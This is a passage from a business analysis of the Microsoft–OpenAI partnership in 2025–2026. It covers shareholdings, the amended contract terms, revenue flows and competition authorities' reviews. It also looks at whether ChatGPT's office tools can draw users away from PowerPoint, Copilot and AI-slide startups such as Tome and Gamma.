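| OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025, perhaps less now | Not a cash investor |
| SoftBank | About 11% at the end of 2025 | At least $30 billion paid in 2025; $30 billion more promised in 2026 |
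| Amazon | Probably about 6% if it pays in full | $50 billion promised in 2026 |
| Nvidia | Probably about 3.5% from the 2026 round | $30 billion promised in 2026 |

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, overtook Microsoft in cash invested in OpenAI during 2025. Amazon promised $50 billion, about four times what Microsoft has paid, but only $15 billion was due at the start, and the rest depended on conditions. The percentages for Amazon and Nvidia are their promised cash divided by $852 billion.

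Microsoft owns more for less money because it invested early, starting with $1 billion in 2019. Microsoft had made ten times its money by October 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

A public share offering would reveal the exact ranking of OpenAI's largest shareholders, because the prospectus would have to list them. OpenAI filed for an offering on June 8, 2026, but did so confidentially, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026).

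### How the contract has changed

The companies rewrote their contract in October 2025 and again in April 2026. Both times they published a summary but not the full text.

Several of the October terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds human intelligence. If OpenAI declared that it had built one, a panel of independent experts would have to confirm it. Until then, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and other companies could get OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This exclusivity covered the API, which lets outside software use a model, but not OpenAI's own products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI could already run on any cloud.

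OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts.

The October arrangement came under strain within four months. In February 2026, OpenAI made Amazon's cloud division the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for running teams of AI agents, and Amazon announced a plan to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) says Microsoft "made some noises about disputing" the deal but did not sue.

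On April 27, Microsoft (2026) published an amended agreement that made such deals possible.

| Subject | October 2025 | Since April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through other clouds | Not allowed for the API until AGI or 2030, with few exceptions | Allowed |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until AGI or 2030 | The same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |
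| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from OpenAI's models | None |
| OpenAI's use of Azure | $250 billion in new purchases | Azure remains the main cloud, and OpenAI's products normally appear there first |

The percentage is 20%, according to a source who spoke to CNBC and whom Quartz (2026) cites. Neither company has published the cap.

OpenAI can now sell through Amazon and Google, and what it will owe Microsoft is capped. Microsoft no longer has to make its own payments, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes as compensation for losing exclusivity. Microsoft also gained some certainty, because a breakthrough at OpenAI can no longer end OpenAI's payments early. Its shares fell about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, so investors seem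 to have thought it lost slightly more than it gained.

The April amendment appears to be the latest. In its annual report, published at the end of July, Microsoft mentioned only the changes of October 2025 and April 2026.

### Does any term limit OpenAI's office products?

No published term of their contract stops OpenAI from competing with Microsoft. Neither summary of the contract contains a promise not to compete, a list of forbidden products, or a right for Microsoft to approve what OpenAI releases. The full contract could contain such a restriction, but this is unlikely, because OpenAI launched Pages and ChatGPT Slides openly, and such a visible breach would almost certainly have led to a dispute.

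Under its terms with Microsoft, OpenAI is still supposed to release its products first on Azure, so Microsoft may well earn money from running Space, unless it can't support the software and chooses not to.

Microsoft's licence could matter more, because it covers OpenAI's products as well as its models until 2032. The October announcement excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights but mentioned no exception for office software. On a plain reading, Microsoft could use technology from ChatGPT Slides to improve PowerPoint. Neither company has said whether the licence works this way, and Microsoft may not want OpenAI's editor.

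### What does Microsoft earn when a customer chooses ChatGPT?

Microsoft is OpenAI's supplier as well as its shareholder. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, and OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that year. In the next three months, revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion, or 11% of Microsoft's total. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, or from search and advertising.

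It is harder to tell how much of this is profit, because Microsoft does not disclose its margins on the business (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). Running AI models takes expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so the profit is probably much smaller than the revenue.

As a shareholder, Microsoft includes part of OpenAI's profits and losses in its own accounts. OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025 and increased it by $207 million in the same quarter of 2026. Neither figure is cash that Microsoft paid or received.

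A simple example brings these interests together. Suppose a company stops spending $100 a month on Copilot and spends it on ChatGPT instead, but keeps its ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription. Two numbers come from the reported terms: OpenAI's 20% payment and Microsoft's 27% stake. The others are assumptions:

- The 20% applies to the whole $100.
- Each product costs $40 in computing to run.
- OpenAI buys half of its computing, $20 worth, from Azure, and Microsoft makes $8 of profit on it.

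Microsoft loses $60 of profit on Copilot, which is the $100 price minus $40 for computing. It gets back $20 as its share of OpenAI's revenue and $8 through Azure. OpenAI has $40 left after paying Microsoft and its computing bills. Microsoft's 27% share of that is $10.80, which adds to the value of its stake but isn't paid in cash. In total, Microsoft recovers $38.80 and is $21.20 worse off.

| Case | Copilot profit | Revenue share | Azure profit | Value of stake | Total for Microsoft |
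|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT replaces Copilot | −$60 | $20 | $8 | $10.80 | −$21.20 |
| ChatGPT replaces Copilot after the payments end | −$60 | $0 | $8 | $16.20 | −$35.80 |
| A customer who would not have bought Copilot buys ChatGPT | $0 | $20 | $8 | $10.80 | $38.80 |
| Google's AI replaces Copilot | −$60 | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$60 |

Different assumptions would change the amounts, but probably not the order of the cases. Microsoft does best when it sells Copilot, and it would much rather lose a customer to OpenAI than to Google. It can even profit from ChatGPT's growth among people who were unlikely to pay for Copilot.

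The cap makes the revenue share less valuable than it looks. If OpenAI is going to reach the cap before 2030 anyway, an extra ChatGPT sale brings Microsoft's payments forward without increasing the total. Microsoft is then already close to the position in the second row of the table. OpenAI is growing fast enough that reaching the cap early is quite possible, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the cap.

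The example also leaves out the worst case for Microsoft, in which a customer gives up Microsoft 365 altogether. The division that includes Office, LinkedIn and Microsoft's business software made an operating profit of $83.9 billion in the year to June 2026, more than three times Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI. Microsoft can afford to lose some Copilot subscriptions to ChatGPT, but its income from OpenAI could not plausibly make up for losing Office.

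### Does Microsoft treat OpenAI as a rival?

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with American regulators, lists "AI-first application companies" among Office's competitors, along with application vendors and web and mobile companies. The "AI-first" description fits OpenAI well, but Microsoft names no company in this passage.

Microsoft doesn't name Google there either, which makes the omission less significant. Two years earlier, in its 2024 report, it listed OpenAI among its competitors in AI and in search advertising. It now says that its AI products compete with those of "frontier model providers", the companies that make the most advanced models, and that some of these companies are its partners. It also warns shareholders that its AI strategy depends in part on outside suppliers, and that many of them compete with it and some are major Azure customers. OpenAI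 is a partner, a supplier, a competitor and a major Azure customer.

Microsoft's products show the rivalry more clearly. Copilot once relied almost entirely on OpenAI's models. By October 2026, users editing a deck with Copilot could choose between Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models, according to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in PowerPoint*. Microsoft also used Anthropic's technology to build Copilot Cowork, an agent similar to ChatGPT Work.

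Microsoft also owns part of Anthropic, and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in the quarter to June 2026. It therefore has a financial interest in both outside companies whose models it offers in PowerPoint. Both also sell AI for office work directly to Microsoft's customers.

Microsoft is also developing its own models, called MAI. On a call with investors in July, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, reported that one of them matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. He also said that an MAI image model had cut processor costs for some PowerPoint work by up to 84%. Microsoft (2026) gave no test results on the call to support the comparison with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. But the claim is believable for routine work, where a small model is often good enough.

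Nadella told the investors that "every model is substitutable" in Microsoft's new system. This was partly a promise of reliability, since customers can keep working if one supplier fails. It also describes a strong bargaining position, because Microsoft has less to fear from a dispute with OpenAI if Copilot can switch to Claude or an MAI model.

The same call showed that the two companies still do a lot of business together. OpenAI runs some of its work on processors that Microsoft designed. ChatGPT also uses Web IQ, a Microsoft service that gives AI systems information from the web, so a slide deck made in ChatGPT may contain facts that Web IQ found.

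Nadella has also given customers a reason to be wary of AI companies, without naming OpenAI. He predicted that buyers would prefer suppliers that can prove they don't use a customer's knowledge for their own benefit (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). "Models are an input," he argued, and a company should keep control of what it knows. The argument suits Microsoft, which already stores its customers' documents and wants the choice of model to matter less than the software around it.

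Microsoft published its next results on October 28, a month after Space opened. In his statement, Nadella promised customers "choice, control, and cost efficiency" and did not mention OpenAI's suite. His July remarks came before Space existed, so they are evidence of Microsoft's general strategy rather than a response to Space.

The two companies' products are also becoming more alike. In July, Nadella announced that Microsoft would combine its Copilot chat, office agents and coding tools in one "super app", which sounds a lot like ChatGPT. InternetUA's *OpenAI запускає власний офісний пакет ChatGPT* (2026) notes that as OpenAI enters Microsoft's market, Microsoft and other software companies such as Salesforce are trying to look more like OpenAI.

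### The power to block an add-in

OpenAI depends on Microsoft most directly through its add-in for PowerPoint, Excel and Word. Microsoft reviews add-ins before listing them in its marketplace and can remove those that break its rules. It also decides which PowerPoint functions an add-in can control. If Microsoft gave Copilot access to a new chart function and withheld it from other companies, OpenAI could do little except complain.

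Microsoft has only partial control over add-ins. An add-in is mostly a web page that runs on the developer's own servers, and a company's administrators can install one for their staff without using the public marketplace. This suits large businesses but is of little use to individuals and small firms. Administrators can also block add-ins, including OpenAI's.

Removing OpenAI's add-in would also hurt Microsoft. PowerPoint is more useful to ChatGPT subscribers if ChatGPT works inside it, and a ban would give them a reason to try OpenAI's own editor. It would also attract regulators. In September 2025, the European Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to sell its office suites without Teams and to help competing programs work with its software. That settlement does not cover AI add-ins, but it shows that the Commission is willing to act when Microsoft uses Office to favour another of its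 products. Microsoft will therefore probably not remove the add-in, and is more likely to delay its access to new functions.

### What competition authorities have decided

Regulators in Britain, the EU and the United States have all examined the partnership. None has ordered the companies to change it.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began examining in December 2023 whether Microsoft had gained enough control over OpenAI for their partnership to count as a merger. This was shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back with Microsoft's support. In March 2025, the CMA decided that the partnership did not count as a merger. It found that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. The CMA stressed that its decision was about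 its legal powers and did not clear the partnership of all competition concerns.

**European Union.** The European Commission similarly found in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI and that merger rules therefore did not apply. It then asked the companies whether their exclusivity terms harmed competitors. It published no decision on this in the following months, and the April 2026 amendment has since removed the main exclusive rights.

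In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, FTC staff published a report warning that such deals could make it hard for AI companies to change cloud providers and could give the investors sensitive information about a competitor's technology and business. The report was a study and made no findings of wrongdoing. The FTC also opened a wider investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, covering cloud computing, software licences and AI. Press reports in early 2026 described it as still active.

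The Next Web mentions British and European scrutiny as a sign that the relationship is awkward, but leaves out how it ended. Both merger reviews looked at whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and both finished well before OpenAI released Space, so neither authority considered OpenAI selling an office suite in competition with its own shareholder. They would now have to ask instead whether the money flowing between the two companies makes either of them compete less hard.

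### Does the partnership weaken the competition?

The events of 2026 are good evidence against what used to be the main worry about the partnership, that Microsoft would absorb its most promising competitor without formally buying it. They also make it unlikely that the two companies had agreed to share the market. OpenAI released products that compete directly with Word and PowerPoint, accepted Amazon as an investor and won the right to sell through other clouds. Microsoft put Anthropic's models into Copilot and developed models of its own.

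But companies that compete openly can still have reasons to hold back. Economists have long observed that a business with a stake in a competitor gains less from taking its customers, because its share of the competitor's profit falls. In the worked example, Microsoft recovers almost two thirds of the Copilot profit it loses when a customer moves to ChatGPT, but none when the customer moves to Google. Microsoft therefore has less reason to cut Copilot's price to compete with ChatGPT than with Google's AI, although in practice a price cut would affect both.

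The revenue share also affects OpenAI's prices. In the example, computing costs $40, so OpenAI would have to charge at least $50 to cover it after paying Microsoft 20%. Without the payment, $40 would be enough. Customers may therefore pay slightly more for ChatGPT because Microsoft invested in OpenAI. As with Microsoft's side of the calculation, this effect disappears once OpenAI is sure to reach the cap.

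Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis that attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft prefers a broader measure, by which nearly 90% of its cloud revenue comes from customers other than the leading AI developers. Both figures can be true, because much of the cloud business has little to do with AI. Either way, a price war that left OpenAI unable to pay its Azure bills would hurt Microsoft badly.

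The stronger case is that OpenAI and Microsoft are real competitors in office software. Microsoft earns so much from Office that it has strong reason to defend it, even against a company it partly owns, and OpenAI needs paying business customers too much to stay out of the market. The companies' financial ties probably affect prices more than which products they release. The most important of these ties is due to end by 2030, but Microsoft's stake has no end date. OpenAI will also continue to need computing power, although it can now buy more of it from Microsoft's competitors.

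## Can ChatGPT draw office work away from PowerPoint and Google Slides?

ChatGPT will probably take over many first drafts long before it replaces the programs where people finish and store them. It has more weekly users than Microsoft 365 has paid business seats. But only a small share of ChatGPT's users have a paid business account, and Microsoft's office business is still growing.

### How large is each side?

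Business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 brought in $102 billion in the year to June 2026, up 16% from the year before, according to Microsoft's annual report, as cited by GeekWire. Consumer subscriptions added $9.2 billion. The business figure works out to about $19 per seat per month across 450 million seats, but it also covers Teams, email, security software and Copilot, so it doesn't show how much PowerPoint earns.

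Google's suite is harder to value because its revenue is part of Google Cloud's, which also includes revenue from renting out computing power and AI models. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which attributes the division's growth to demand for AI from businesses.

The table compares user numbers. The Microsoft 365 total comes from *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026), and the Workspace figures come from Google Cloud. Google's *Q4 earnings call* gives the figure for Gemini Enterprise, an AI product for companies that Google sells separately from Workspace.

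| Product | Size | What the number counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 for business | About 470 million | Paid seats | October 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Over 30 million | Paid seats | July 2026 |
| Google Workspace | Over 3 billion | Users, including free accounts | December 2025 |
| Google Workspace | Over 11 million | Paying customers | December 2025 |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | Users | October 2026 |
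| Gemini Enterprise | Over 8 million | Paid seats | Early 2026 |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly users | September 2026 |
| ChatGPT for business | Over 9 million | Paying users | February 2026 |

These numbers measure different things. A seat is a licence for one person, while a Google customer is a whole organization, which could be a shop with two employees or a bank with 50,000. Workspace would have 110 million paid seats if its customers averaged ten each, and 330 million if they averaged 30. ChatGPT's weekly users include people who only ask for a recipe. The same person can appear in every row.

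Not everyone with a Microsoft seat uses PowerPoint either. Much of the recent growth in seats came from small businesses and from plans for frontline workers, such as shop assistants, who may never make a deck. *RIP AI Slides 2022-2026*, Asplund's article for the investment research firm Sacra, puts PowerPoint's monthly users at more than 300 million.

The fairest comparison is between the paid AI products. In early 2026, ChatGPT had about 9 million paying business users and Copilot had 15 million paid seats. Copilot reached 20 million in the spring and 30 million by the summer. ChatGPT's business total has probably grown since February, so comparing its February figure with Copilot's later ones would be wrong.

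Agent use is even harder to measure. OpenAI counted more than 4 million weekly users of Codex in April 2026, but many of them were programmers, and ChatGPT Work did not exist yet. In October, Microsoft reported in its *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that Copilot's daily users had grown more than fivefold in a year. Microsoft did not give the starting number, so the growth rate cannot show whether more people use Copilot or ChatGPT for office work.

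Microsoft (2025) reported 150 million monthly users for the whole Copilot family, which includes assistants for programmers and consumers. That was ten times the number of paid office seats it reported three months later.

### What ties a company to its suite

Switching costs are the money, time and trouble of moving from one product to another. For an office suite, they arise from file formats, stored documents, permissions, administration, training and bundled prices. OpenAI can reduce some of these costs with exported files, connected apps and add-ins.

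File formats are less of a reason to stay with PowerPoint or Google Slides than they used to be. A company can export a deck from ChatGPT Slides and send it to a client who has never used ChatGPT. Export works less well when the file has to go back and forth. If the client changes six slides in PowerPoint and returns the deck, someone has to bring those changes into ChatGPT or continue in PowerPoint.

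A company's stored documents are a stronger reason to stay with Microsoft or Google. Ten years of presentations in SharePoint contain old prices, customer names and explanations that employees still need. ChatGPT can connect to SharePoint and Google Drive and search them, so a company can try it without moving its files. But while the files stay there, the company still needs its Microsoft or Google subscription.

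On its July call, Microsoft described the data in customers' accounts as the most valuable in the world. Its Work IQ service gives agents information from emails, meetings and chats as well as documents. If someone asks for a deck about a delayed project, the agent may find the reason for the delay in a chat the user didn't attach.

Google is making Workspace more accessible to outside agents. Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* lists the general release of servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. The same release introduced usage tiers and more administrator controls. This may make it easier for ChatGPT to work with Google's files, but Google decides how much access an agent gets.

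Permissions, which determine who can open or edit each file, are difficult to move. SharePoint's permissions are not stored in the PowerPoint file, so they are lost when the file is exported. After a large move, somebody would have to recreate them and check that confidential information, such as salary figures, had not become visible to everyone. An add-in avoids this problem because the file stays where it is.

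Administration is a bigger issue for large companies than for small ones. Large companies have IT departments that open accounts for new employees, close them when people leave, and keep records for lawyers and auditors. In *OpenAI ChatGPT Work Ships Files, Not Just Chat* (Patience, 2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum expects audit records and limits on connected apps to matter more to buyers than another benchmark result. OpenAI offers controls for administrators, but a company that adopts ChatGPT and keeps Microsoft 365 has two systems to manage, and using an add-in doesn't remove the extra work.

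AI probably weakens training more than any other reason to stay with PowerPoint. Experts know where to find hundreds of functions, but someone who can ask for "a chart that compares the three hotels" needs less of that knowledge. The same request also works in Copilot or Gemini, so it becomes easier to leave ChatGPT too.

Bundled pricing may be the strongest reason companies keep PowerPoint, since a company that drops it but keeps the rest of Microsoft 365 saves nothing. Microsoft has extended this approach with E7, which bundles Copilot, its security and account software, and Agent 365, a tool for managing agents. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, deployed E7 to 400,000 employees in the summer of 2026.

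Exports, connections and add-ins therefore make ChatGPT easy to use alongside an existing suite, but they do much less to help a company leave that suite.

### What would a firm of 100 people pay?

Suppose a firm with 100 employees wants AI help with its documents and presentations. Microsoft 365 Business Standard, which includes the installed Office programs and email, costs $14 per person per month. Copilot Business, for firms with up to 300 users, costs $21, and ChatGPT Business costs $20. These are US list prices from mid-2026 with annual billing, before tax and promotions, and may have changed.

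| Choice | Per person per month | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 with Copilot | $14 + $21 = $35 | $42,000 |
| Microsoft 365 with ChatGPT Business | $14 + $20 = $34 | $40,800 |
| ChatGPT Business alone | $20 | $24,000 |

The first two choices cost almost the same, and a small change in price could make the other one cheaper. ChatGPT Business cost $25 until April 2026. At that price, the second choice would cost $46,800.

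Copilot's list price for larger companies is $30, but Directions on Microsoft reports that many get 20% to 40% off. Those companies therefore pay $18 to $24, close to the small-business price.

Firms may pay more than the subscription price. CRN reports that Microsoft's resellers are preparing for usage-based billing to be on by default for some services under Copilot Business licences. OpenAI also charges for extra use through credits. An employee who runs long agent tasks every day could cost the firm far more than a colleague who asks for one presentation a month.

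ChatGPT alone saves the firm $16,800 a year compared with the second choice, but few firms could work this way for long. The firm would have to do without mailboxes at its own address, a shared calendar, the installed Word, Excel and PowerPoint programs, and Microsoft's video meetings. It would also have no spreadsheet editor inside ChatGPT until Sheets arrives.

The firm could buy email separately. Microsoft's Business Basic plan costs $7 per person and includes mailboxes, which would bring the total to $32,400. But it also includes browser versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so the firm would have Microsoft's suite again.

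A cheaper solution is to buy AI only for the people who need it. Microsoft 365 for all 100 employees costs $16,800 a year, and ChatGPT Business for 25 of them costs $6,000. The total of $22,800 is less than the price of ChatGPT for everyone, and nobody loses email or Excel. This arrangement makes sense for many small firms, and with it OpenAI gains customers while Microsoft keeps its Office subscriptions.

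### How do the rivals' strategies differ?

Microsoft adds AI to a suite that companies already buy, and charges extra for most of the AI. It is moving from a fixed price per person to a fixed price plus usage charges. On the October call, Nadella described Copilot as "the new OS for work", meaning the operating system through which people would reach everything else. The combined app he promised in July has Office built in.

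Google also owns its suite, but it has included Gemini in its ordinary business plans since January 2025. In its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Google described an integrated set of chips, models, data and software, with Gemini built into Workspace and its other cloud products. Google depends less on other AI companies than Microsoft does, because it can develop the model and the presentation program together.

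Google also sells a separate business assistant, Gemini Enterprise, whose paid monthly users rose 40% in one quarter, according to Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). Google can therefore sell AI to a company that uses Microsoft 365 without persuading it to give up PowerPoint.

Anthropic has no office suite of its own to protect. Its assistant, Claude, has made PowerPoint files since October 2025 and also works inside Microsoft's programs. In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that can build a deck from files on the user's computer. It later added Claude Design, which lets users set a house style, edit slides directly and export them to the design programs Figma or Canva.

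Patience compares Cowork with ChatGPT Work. Cowork runs in Claude's desktop app and works directly with local files, which appeals to law firms and banks that don't want to send sensitive files through an agent in the cloud. ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud, so it is easier to use from several devices and to share its results. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Cowork still has to send the text it works on to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers.

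Anthropic is also a serious competitor for business customers. In survey data cited by Patience, its share of use among large organizations rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026. OpenAI was still ahead, but many companies evidently use both.

OpenAI combines these approaches by offering add-ins for Microsoft's programs and its own suite, Space. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) compared Space to a combination of Slack, Notion and Google Drive. OpenAI is therefore competing with chat, notes and storage software as well as PowerPoint.

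Doing both lets OpenAI earn money from cautious customers now and offer them Space later. But OpenAI has to maintain two sets of tools, and if the PowerPoint add-in becomes very good, some users will have less reason to try ChatGPT Slides.

### Do people want AI in familiar tools or new ones?

In a familiar program, the company's template is already there, colleagues know how to comment, and nobody has to export a file and check whether the layout changed. Patience considers Copilot's ability to work inside documents, including its use of tracked changes, a real advantage over ChatGPT Work. He wrote this in July, before OpenAI released its Word add-in, so the gap may now be smaller.

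A new tool can work differently from the start. In an OpenAI demonstration that Patience describes, ChatGPT Work combined a PDF, user interviews, a security review and three open browser tabs into a deck in about 90 seconds, using the presenter's template. PowerPoint users would normally have gathered that material first, with little help from the program.

New tools can also do without fixed, rectangular slides. Gamma's decks are more like web pages, which can change shape to suit a screen or a document. This helps when people read a deck on a phone, but is less useful to a manager who has to combine 12 slides with a colleague's PowerPoint file.

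Large employers are willing to buy AI from the company that already supplies their office suite, which gives familiar tools an advantage. NHS England is rolling out Microsoft's Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and Volkswagen announced in October that it plans to deploy Copilot to more than 330,000 employees. The number of customers with over 50,000 Copilot seats grew more than eightfold in a year.

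But only about 6.5% of Microsoft 365 business seats had Copilot in July, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026). The article says this leaves Copilot plenty of room to grow but is a modest result after three years of heavy promotion. It also says large deals tend to close in the last quarter of Microsoft's financial year, when customers can get discounts. The jump from 20 to 30 million seats may therefore overstate the usual pace.

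A purchase also reflects the employer's preferences more than the employee's. *Azure Tops $100B, Copilot Paid Seats Jump to 30M* describes a leaked Microsoft memo, first reported by The Decoder in July, that put weekly use at only 20% to 30% of paid Copilot users. Later that month, Nadella told investors that average weekly engagement with Copilot matched that of Outlook and Teams. The two claims are hard to reconcile, though the memo may describe an earlier period, and "engagement" could refer to how intensively people use Copilot rather than how many use it.

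Time savings would be a better measure. Nadella cited a trial in which Copilot saved NHS employees an average of 43 minutes a day. He did not explain how the trial measured the savings, and the trial did not compare Copilot with ChatGPT.

Surveys of current users have a different weakness. Google (2025) published a comparison of Workspace and Microsoft 365 based on 1,600 employees in seven countries, about half of whom used each suite. Such a survey can show how people feel about the suite their employer gave them, but not whether they would leave it for an AI tool. This one also took place more than a year before Space opened.

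Customers show little sign so far of leaving Microsoft. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports that Microsoft 365's business cloud revenue grew 18% in the quarter to September 2026, adjusted for unusual revenue a year earlier. Seat growth slowed from 6% to 5%, which Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, partly blamed on weaker sales of the older E3 plan and of products sold separately. Space was open for only one day of that quarter, so it can't explain the slowdown.

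The results for early 2027 will be more informative, but they may not show a shift away from PowerPoint, because employees could make most of their decks in ChatGPT while their employer keeps paying for PowerPoint. Microsoft's revenue would then look healthy for years after the shift. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how many decks people finish in ChatGPT Slides without exporting them.

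On current evidence, familiar tools have the advantage for work that a company manages closely, such as reports to clients. ChatGPT has a better chance with early drafts and with small teams that have few old files. OpenAI will find it harder to persuade a large company to keep its documents mainly in Space.

### What happened to Tome, Gamma and Canva?

Independent companies were making slides with AI before OpenAI had its own editor. Tome, founded in 2020, was among the first to let people create a deck by typing a request. According to Asplund, it raised $81 million and attracted 10 million users, but its annual recurring revenue reached only $3.5 million, or 35 cents per user.

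Tome then tried to sell to larger businesses and later moved into customer relationship management software, which tracks sales and customers. It had many users in the market it left, but few of them would pay.

Gamma, also founded in 2020, added AI in 2023 and did much better with a similar idea. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $30.5 million at the end of 2024 to $102 million in October 2025, and Asplund reports that it stayed profitable after raising only $19 million. In November 2025, investors valued it at $2.1 billion. Gamma has also expanded into websites, documents and social media images, so it now depends less on presentations.

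Canva already had a large business when it began offering AI slides. It makes design software for non-designers, who may use it for both posters and slide decks. Asplund puts its monthly users at 265 million, and Sacra puts its annual recurring revenue at $4 billion. Canva can add AI to its presentation tool without relying on that tool to support the company.

### Are slides now a feature?

Asplund makes the strongest version of this claim, writing that "AI slides as a standalone category is dead". He argues that a slide deck is now one of many things a general AI product can make. Claude, ChatGPT, Canva, Figma, Microsoft 365 and the software-building tool Replit all generate slides. A model that can write code for a web page can usually write code for a slide too.

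Part of this is well supported. The main AI companies now include slide-making in subscriptions that people buy for other reasons. Manus and Genspark, which make general AI agents, also offer slides as one product among several. Asplund estimates Manus's annualized revenue at $127 million in 2025 and Genspark's at $250 million in March 2026, both above Gamma's last reported figure.

But there still seems to be a market for products like Gamma. Its revenue more than tripled in less than a year, when PowerPoint already had Copilot and Canva had AI tools. That revenue is tiny beside Microsoft's, but a product that would be a minor feature for Microsoft can still support a profitable small company.

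Gamma's revenue figure dates from October 2025, the month Anthropic gave Claude its PowerPoint tools. OpenAI's PowerPoint add-in and ChatGPT Slides came later, so the figure doesn't show whether Gamma kept growing against these competitors or whether its customers began to make their decks in products they already paid for.

Tome is weaker support for Asplund's claim than it seems. Its low revenue shows that a popular free tool can fail to attract paying customers, which was a problem even before every chatbot could make slides. Sacra also sells research on private technology companies, including Gamma, and bold predictions help it attract readers.

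The claim is more convincing if it applies only to new companies. A startup that only makes slides now has to offer something that ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot don't, and keep that advantage as their models improve. It also has to keep its customers, and Asplund reports that a typical generative AI app retains only 14% of its users after one month. Many people need a presentation only occasionally and have no reason to keep paying in between.

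An established company with millions of users can respond by adding other products, as Gamma has done. NextSlide was less than a year old when its team moved to OpenAI, so it had little time to attract that many users. Selling to a company with hundreds of millions of users was a reasonable way to reach more people.

### Why OpenAI needs paying office users

OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion in late September 2026, according to an Axios report that Scribner links to. Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of regular income scaled to a full year, so it can be higher than what a fast-growing company earned in the past 12 months.

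Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and every answer they receive costs OpenAI money, so business customers are very important to the company. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that businesses supplied more than 40% of its revenue and predicted that they would supply as much as consumers by the end of the year.

Office work suits a subscription because people do it every week. A team that keeps its reports and decks in Space has more to lose by cancelling than someone who asks an occasional question. The difficulty of switching would help OpenAI keep customers, as it now helps Microsoft.

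Subscriptions alone would have to grow a lot to change OpenAI's finances. At $20 a month, ten million more business users would bring in $2.4 billion a year, or about 3.4% of $70 billion. Adding 30 million, as many as Copilot had in July, would bring in $7.2 billion, or about 10%.

Microsoft's income from Copilot is uncertain for the same reason OpenAI's would be. Thirty million seats at the $30 list price would bring in $10.8 billion a year, but an average discount of 30% would reduce this to about $7.6 billion. Copilot has been a success by most standards, but it would add only modestly to a business that already takes in $102 billion.

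Usage charges could bring OpenAI more revenue from office customers than the seat price alone. The number of Microsoft Copilot customers using paid credits rose more than 75% in the quarter to September, which is encouraging. But customers may use agents less once they see the bill, which would limit the gain.

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public adds to the pressure to grow. Its spring valuation of $852 billion is about 12 times its annualized revenue in September. Microsoft's market value of $3.81 trillion is about 11.5 times its revenue in the last financial year. But Microsoft makes a large profit, while OpenAI has made heavy losses, so OpenAI's investors are paying for growth that has yet to happen.

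Investors will also compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which filed for a share offering first and has been gaining business customers quickly. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, but investors will want to know how many pay, how much computing they use and how many renew. If OpenAI's prospectus includes renewal rates for business customers, those rates will be a better guide to the future of Space than the number of people who have tried it.
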